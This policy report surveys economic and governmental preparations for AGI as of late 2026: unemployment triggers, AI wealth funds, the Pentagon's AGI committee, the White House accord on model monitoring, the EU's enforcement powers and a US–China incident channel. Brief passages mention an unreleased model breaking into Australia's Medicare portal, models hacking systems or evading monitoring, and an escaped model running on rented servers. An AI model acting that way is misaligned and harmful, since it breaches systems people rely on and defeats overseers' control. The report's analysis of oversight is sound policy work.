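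A government could set up a fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays money to the public. If AI replaced most workers, the shares would probably rise sharply just as wages fell, so the fund would pay most when people needed it most. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would be worth little, but fewer people would need it.

Ownership also gives the government a reason to be lenient with the companies it regulates, since a strict safety rule could lower the value of its shares. Voting power makes this conflict harder to avoid. Reason objects that governments manage money poorly, citing $1.48 trillion of debt in state and local pension plans.

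A fund also needs a rule for spending its income. In June Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support government stakes in AI companies. But income from the government's existing shareholdings has no defined use, and Fortune (2026) found no rule that would direct AI income to people AI has harmed.

### Proposals from politicians and independent experts

Several proposals in Congress are more specific than the companies' papers. A bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. It would also cover more kinds of worker and set minimum federal standards (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). States run the system today, so benefits depend heavily on where a person lives.

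Gene Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft, who worked on economic policy for Democratic presidents, have proposed a $46 billion plan to respond to economic dislocation from AI. The largest part, according to *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI ‘Dislocation’* in the conservative Free Beacon, is $20 billion over five years for firms that find ways to avoid layoffs, such as moving staff to new roles or shortening the working week on full pay.

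| Proposal | Who proposed it | How it works | Trigger | Who pays, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Wealth Fund | OpenAI | Citizens share in returns from AI-driven growth | None | Not settled |
| Investment accounts | Anthropic | People build up savings before they need them | None; starts now | Government, perhaps with shares from AI companies |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Anthropic | Extensions begin automatically in every state | About 10% unemployment | Government, at first by borrowing |
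| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Senator Wyden | Benefits last 52 weeks and cover more workers | 8.5% unemployment | Government |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Senator Sanders | The public owns half of the biggest AI companies | None | Existing shareholders, through half of their ownership |
| Worker trust fund | Senator Mark Kelly | Pays for benefits and retraining | None reported | Large technology companies, through a tax |
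| Token tax | Representative Greg Casar | Taxes AI use, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes) | Rate rises with unemployment | AI companies |
| Retention, training and better data | Sperling and Leibenluft | Grants to firms, states and federal agencies | None reported | Federal government, $46 billion |

### Automatic triggers and the choice of indicator

A government can write an automatic trigger into law, which releases support when an indicator crosses a set level. Legislators debate the terms once, and payments then start without another vote. The United States has had one since 1970, when Congress created the Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that this trigger can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

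Unemployment is the obvious indicator because governments already measure it regularly and people understand it. Officials also don't have to prove that AI caused a particular job loss. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI's idea of helping particular industries on these grounds. It compares the idea to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme whose restrictive rules kept workers from getting help.

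But a high threshold could miss a lot of harm. About 7 million more Americans would have to be out of work for unemployment to rise from June's 4.3 per cent to Wyden's threshold of 8.5 per cent, assuming a labour force of 170 million. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, the rate will rise slowly. Even after it reaches the threshold, longer benefits may not help graduates who have never had a job and don't qualify for them. Anthropic's basic-needs payments would cover some of these people.

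| Indicator | What it would catch | What it could miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Widespread job loss from any cause | People who stop looking for work or accept much lower pay |
| Youth employment in exposed occupations | A fall in hiring before any layoffs | Causes other than AI; the result also depends on researchers' methods |
| Labour's share of national income | Profits growing at the expense of wages | Hardship in one region or occupation |
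| Layoffs that employers attribute to AI | A direct link to the cause | Vacancies that firms never fill, and layoffs that they explain some other way |

A government could combine two of these, for example by acting when either unemployment is high or youth employment falls sharply. That would catch more harm but also cause more false alarms.

Taxes can also have triggers. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, which announces a $250 million OpenAI Foundation programme, Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that tax rates could respond to indicators such as labour's share of income. In the illustrative country above, a law could raise the capital tax to 18 per cent once the labour share fell to 50 per cent, and investors would at least know the rule before they invested.

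Legislators also have to decide when support stops. After an ordinary recession, unemployment falls and the extra payments end. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, unemployment might never fall below the threshold for ending the payments, and they would become a permanent expense. If the law required a review after, say, two years, legislators would have to decide what should replace them.

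### What have governments enacted or funded?

The American bills on AI and employment had stalled in Congress by the eve of the midterm elections, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which relays the New York Times. Even a bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, which would only require companies to report more about AI-related layoffs, had not advanced. Most Republicans followed President Trump's hands-off approach.

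The Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Wyden will have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress, and Trump can veto it.

Some of the companies' proposals already exist in part. The US government puts money into investment accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them to adults. But the 2025 budget law cut back Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and SNAP, which helps them buy food. Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Advancing America's Prosperity* (2025) reports that the law will increase the federal deficit by an estimated $3.4 trillion over ten years, so a later government may find it harder to borrow for an AI emergency.

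Many other countries would start with less social protection. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52 per cent of the world's population has any.

### Is ordinary labour policy enough?

The case for ordinary policy starts from the fact that AI has not yet caused widespread job losses. Workers who lose their jobs need income and help finding new ones, whether the cause is AI, a trade dispute or a bankrupt employer. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for strengthening the safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". This would be worth doing even if AI progress stalled.

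Governments also risk overreacting to the first job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation. If that holds for AI, early employment figures will look worse than the eventual result, and a government that taxed AI heavily in response could delay the new jobs.

Critics warn that longer benefits reduce the incentive to look for work. Ira Stoll of the Free Beacon quotes an economics textbook by Greg Mankiw in support. Anthropic cites studies of the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to discourage job searches. Both can be right, since longer benefits may lead people to search less when jobs are plentiful, but people have little to gain from searching harder when few employers are hiring.

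The strongest argument that ordinary policy would be too slow is its record in 2020. Many US states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that couldn't handle the number of claims. They took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A law that releases money automatically won't help if the state can't deliver the money.

Retraining could also fail if AI improves at many kinds of office work at once. When one factory closes, its workers can train for jobs elsewhere, but a laid-off clerk could spend a year training as a paralegal and find that law firms had stopped hiring too. Anthropic accepts that if AI can do most people's work, there may be no realistic combination of retraining and job matching that would restore full employment.

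A government can start by modernizing its benefit system, which is useful on either view. Modern systems take years to build, and some forecasters think AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. A state could test its current system by running a month of simulated claims, at 2020 levels, through a copy of it.

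## What have governments put in place?

Much of AGI preparedness, including most of the economic measures that politicians and companies discussed in 2026, still consists of proposals. By early December 2026, governments had passed a few laws, announced several new bodies and signed one voluntary agreement with AI companies. A law is binding until a legislature repeals it, but whoever made an announcement can drop it at any time. Showing that a measure works takes a test, an audit or a real emergency.

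### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

A United States law explicitly orders the Department of Defense to prepare for AGI. Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy secretary co-chairs the committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer.

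The committee's main duties are to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, and over what period
- assess what adversaries are doing, including any attempt to build AGI, and develop defences
- work out how commanders would oversee advanced AI and override it
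- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the department would need.

It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The law's requirements expire on 31 December 2027.

The U.S. defense law that mandates a steering committee on AGI doesn't define the term. A similar bill in Congress would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. When negotiators published the law's final text, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities at any task. That is much more demanding than a definition covering only "most economically useful" work, so the committee will have to choose a definition before it can say how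 close AGI is.

It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has set up the committee or whether the committee has met. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public evidence of either up to 30 June, and none seems to have appeared since. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the report could be the first public evidence of the committee's work.

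Basumallik and colleagues also point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. It may meet only three or four times before the report is due, and its members are busy enough that they may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. They are hopeful that senior officials could use the committee to force the department to plan, but they also describe an outcome in which junior staff draft a report that satisfies Congress and leaves out the disagreements.

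The Pentagon's record with a similar body is discouraging. Its Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division that organised it was busy with other work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in October 2026 that the council still had no charter setting out who did what or how often it met. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that, as of February, the division had filled three of its 10 posts. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan. A statute fixes how often the new committee meets, which gives it some protection against a similar lapse.

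Pressure from individual legislators may help too. On 3 March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. In his letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he suggested six subjects, including whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States could find a secret Chinese data centre from signs such as its power use and cooling. These are good questions, but none of the six subjects covers what the Pentagon would do if an American model escaped.

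Section 1533 of the same act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and research systems don't count. The Pentagon would therefore not have to assess a new frontier model by January 2028 if only 20 intelligence analysts were trying it out.

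The other measure is a proposed amendment of 16 June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026). It would give the chief digital and AI officer a permanent duty to prepare the department for the national security implications of AGI. The duty would outlast the steering committee. But that officer oversees the division that filled three of 10 posts, so the duty would need money and staff.

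The Pentagon's leaders have mostly demanded speed. In a January memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with about 80,000 users of AI before the platform existed (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*). Adoption on this scale makes a plan for the next generation of models more urgent.

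### Testing frontier models under the June order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal measure on testing frontier models before release. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to do two things. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) put the deadline at 1 August in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

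Agencies first had to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can find out whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The company and the government can then choose those partners together.

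This resembles Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April. One problem with that release was that CISA reportedly had no access to the model. The order may fix this by directing CISA to help other agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A separate clearinghouse under the Treasury is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

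Developers can decline to take part, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, already ran a voluntary testing programme, so the larger change is that the NSA director now decides which models matter most.

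The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens or automating AI research. The 30 days of access also come shortly before release, which is too late for some of the dangers that surfaced in 2026. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well any of this works because the benchmark is secret and the order doesn't require agencies to publish how many models companies submit.

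### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report carried by WSVN.

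Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. The monitoring is meant to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking other systems in ways nobody intended.

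The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies, and the White House announced some dates, according to a Reuters report published by CNA.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
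| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies could meet every deadline even if no auditor had finished any work. They also write the minimum standards themselves, so one company's minimum could be far below another's unless they agree on a common one. The accord does say they will meet to establish standards and best practices.

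Officials may not see the results either. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors and internal teams report to the company's board committee. A board that learns its company's models can evade monitoring would have good reason to act, but the accord's four steps don't include telling the government, which is the most useful thing an auditor could do for a state trying to prepare.

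Reactions differed mainly over how much to trust the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Associated Press noted that some of the companies already did part of what they had promised.

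The accord allows for Pascal's view, stating that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. It may already have a little legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that advertised an external auditor it had never hired would risk such action. The threat of such action is much weaker than a rule the government could enforce directly.

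The administration chose this approach deliberately. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump argues that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that existing federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

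Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a social media post, quoted in part in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. He made the Force responsible for coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It would also protect Americans' interests and handle the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure among those the Force will consult.

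| Member | Main post | What the post brings |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (head) | Director of National Intelligence | Oversight of the intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection and competition law |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering | Military research; also a member of the Pentagon's steering committee by virtue of his post |
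| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Federal recruitment |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Access to the president |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Financial system; the cyber clearinghouse |

The last two names come from Carter. The members suit several of the jobs an AI emergency would involve. Kupor could help with the shortage of technical staff, and Bessent had already warned the banks about Mythos.

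Clayton's experience is in law and finance. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He doesn't need to understand model training if his staff do, and an intelligence director is well placed to find out what other countries are building. But he described the Force's priority in terms of the race with China, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with AI's other risks. That might be true of a foreign attack, but it's much less obviously true of an accident, since a country that hurries may be more likely to have one.

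Some of the president's remaining advisers also have a large stake in the outcome. The same AFP report names Jensen Huang among those still advising Trump on AI. Huang's company sells most of the industry's chips, and he signed the accord that the Force is helping to carry out.

Trump had said he would model the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, but the two have little in common legally. Congress created the Space Force in a defence act and gives it a budget. A social media post can't give anyone new legal powers, so the Super Intelligence Force has only those its members already hold. Its first known product will be a report on AI's risks and opportunities, reportedly due within 120 days. Counting from 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's report and the last of the accord's deadlines.

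### The Justice Department's task force

The US Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI across the department. The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general chair it, and its members include the FBI and the National Security Division.

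Under the memo, the task force organises enforcement, stops offices from interfering with one another's cases, recommends priorities, deals with the Super Intelligence Force, takes over civil litigation on AI, and writes guidance on prosecutions and company compliance. At the task force's request, prosecutors should tell it when they want to open an AI case, and again before they bring charges or settle. The task force doesn't appear to need to approve the case, but National Law Review expects this extra step to slow investigations.

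The memo covers misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. It would help if thieves had put the stolen model on rented computers. If no person had committed a crime, the FBI agents on the task force would know whom to contact but might have no case to bring.

The task force also absorbs an earlier one, which Attorney General Pam Bondi announced in January to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws impose most of the reporting requirements on American developers. The same lawyers could therefore prosecute someone for misusing a model while asking a court to strike down the law that required its developer to report incidents.

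### What could the new Congress change?

The Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027. The Pentagon committee's report, the accord's January deadlines and the Force's report all fall within its first month, so Democratic committee chairs will have plenty to investigate. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without a new law. For instance, they could ask the steering committee's chairs under oath how often it had met.

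Passing laws will be harder. By Lau and colleagues' figures, the Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, four short of the 60 normally needed to end a debate. To override a presidential veto, they would need two-thirds of both houses, which means 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 members of the House, where they have 259. Any AI law that Trump opposes will therefore need many Republican votes.

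Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends. Those still pending include the AI Kill Switch Act and the bill Bernie Sanders introduced on 23 September to pause advanced AI development until safeguards exist.

The annual defence act is the best prospect for federal AI legislation, because Congress passes one every year. Basumallik and colleagues reported in July that drafts of the next act included provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. They also warned that it could include another attempt to override state AI laws, after negotiators dropped one shortly before the last act passed. The White House has separately proposed a national legislative framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as not enacted.

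### China's emergency plan and response guide

China has included AI in its general emergency planning, which the British government has so far only partly done. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the entry can cover accidents as well as attacks. Because the plan is addressed to officials, listing AI gives ministries and provinces a reason to prepare for an AI emergency, but it doesn't show that any of them could contain one.

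TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, gives more practical advice in its guide to handling security incidents in generative AI services. It advises providers to prepare a response plan, watch for incidents, sort them by severity, deal with them and review what went wrong, all of which is ordinary good practice in cybersecurity. A provider doesn't break the law merely by departing from this guidance.

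China's 2023 rules on generative AI impose binding duties. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Much of this work has nothing to do with AGI, because "illegal content" in China includes a lot of political speech. The rules exempt research and development on AI that a company hasn't offered to the Chinese public. An unreleased model that was speeding up its developer's own research would therefore be exempt, as it would be from most rules elsewhere.

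Chinese officials have other ways of making a company cooperate, and could probably shut down a data centre faster than an American judge could rule on a shutdown. But they would be acting with almost none of the safeguards in the British and American proposals. They would also need someone to notice the problem and tell Beijing, and a local manager may be reluctant to report a failure that would end his career.

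Foreign governments know little about how well the system would work. In his letter, Banks asked which officials shape China's thinking on AGI, how Chinese developers examine their models for national security risks, and how well the Pentagon can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release.

### The European Union's new powers

The EU has gone furthest in giving itself legal powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its powers come in stages:

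1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these aren't enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market.
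4. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. These powers would let European officials check a developer's claims without the developer's permission, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do.

The European Commission's powers are only four months old, and they were designed for supervision, not emergencies. A fine, or an order to withdraw a model from the European market, won't stop a copy already running in Virginia. The Commission also needs engineers who can use the access it demands, because a developer could send a complete set of files that nobody in Brussels has time to examine.

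RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations proposed an "AGI Preparedness Report" to fill the planning gap. It remains a proposal from outside government, and the Commission has no duty to commission the report or reply. A Commission spokesperson had already endorsed preparing for different scenarios, which is close to what Negele and colleagues want, but did not make anyone responsible for it.

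### The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

Britain has one of the most experienced state evaluators of AI, but no law requires companies to use it. The Labour government promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The cyber security bill before Parliament might let ministers give directions to a British cloud company, but it is about networks and essential services.

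Responsibility for AGI preparedness is spread across several bodies. AISI tests models, the NCSC handles cyber incidents and the Cabinet Office runs the national risk register. The technology department kept the separate register that included loss of control, and it has reportedly been abolished. A minister responsible for everything from data protection to AGI will spend most of their time on issues other than AGI. The government could quickly clarify who is responsible by naming one minister and one senior official.

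Canada also has a testing body, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which it launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute and the scenarios that Canadian officials discussed in Ottawa and later published form a real programme of research and foresight, but neither gives anyone new powers in an emergency.

In 2026, Australia learned more from the Medicare breach than most governments have learned from planning. In October, the government was considering a reporting duty, which would require legislation. The breach also showed that officials need to have the country's AI Safety Institute on their list of people to call, a change they can make without a new law.

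### The US–China channel

Before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Sanders called on the two to negotiate a pause in advanced AI development. They agreed only to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios and Reuters reported. Washington announced both on 25 September, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

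The incident channel is the more useful of the two in an emergency. Players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise had wanted a private line of this kind. If copies of a model turned up on Chinese and American servers on the same night, officials could use the channel to say they had not launched them.

Even with a line of communication, the side that lost control of a model might keep quiet for fear of being blamed for the damage or having the model copied. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, who answers at night and how much technical detail to share. They could also rehearse with an invented case to check whether the person who answers has the authority to act.

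### The measures compared

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it can compel | Next deadline | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Enacted; no public record of a meeting | Nothing outside the department | 31 January 2027 | None public |
| June order on frontier models | In force since 2 June 2026 | Agencies to build tests; developers can decline | None after 1 August | The benchmark is classified |
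| White House accord | Voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 | Nothing | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None until auditors start work |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced on 4 October 2026 | Only what its members' own agencies can | About 1 February 2027 | None yet |
| Justice Department task force | Set up on 13 October 2026 | Prosecutions and lawsuits under existing law | None | Too new to judge |
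| China's plan and TC260 guide | Official policy; the guide is advisory | Officials to plan; separate rules bind public AI services | None | No public test of an AI emergency |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Enacted; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documents, access, withdrawal from the market and fines | None | Four months old |
| European "AGI Preparedness Report" | Proposed in December 2025 | Nothing | None | Does not exist yet |
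| UK AI Security Institute | Operating; no frontier AI bill | Nothing; access is by agreement | None | Published test results |
| US–China incident channel | Announced on 25 September 2026 | Nothing | Exchange due by November | Needs a rehearsal or a real incident |

### Does coordination without powers achieve anything?

The American bodies coordinate and advise but can't make a developer do anything. The steering committee writes a report, the Force brings officials together, and the task force enforces existing laws. If one of the six companies has not hired an auditor by 1 January, the White House can complain, and the company can say it needs more time. In the rented-computer case, an engineer who found an unreleased model running would have no new duty to tell the federal government.

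Defenders can answer that the members of these bodies already have considerable powers, and that the usual problem is getting them to act together. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, similarly said in 2025 that the Pentagon had plenty of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The GAO's audit supports this. Officials from four parts of the department reported problems that more collaboration could have eased during the months when the Responsible AI Working Council didn't meet. A working Super Intelligence Force might also have got Mythos to CISA in April, since other agencies reportedly had the model already.

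Voluntary measures are also quicker than legislation. The accord's deadlines fall within about four months of its signature. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A legislature that began drafting a similar law now might finish after some forecast dates for AGI.

The defenders are right about failures inside government, such as a warning that nobody passes on or an agency that lacks a model another agency has. Their reply is much weaker when the information or the machine belongs to a company that does not want to cooperate. Five of the six signatories compete to build the most capable models, and the one that does the least auditing may release its next model first. This competition is a reason to turn the accord's steps into law, which its signatories say may eventually make sense, and to require auditors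 to send serious findings to a state evaluator.

Someone also has to keep coordination going. The Pentagon's council lapsed because its organisers had more pressing work, and the GAO's remedy was a charter that set its members' duties and how often they met. A public charter for the Super Intelligence Force would cost almost nothing, and it could list a telephone number for cloud companies to call outside office hours.
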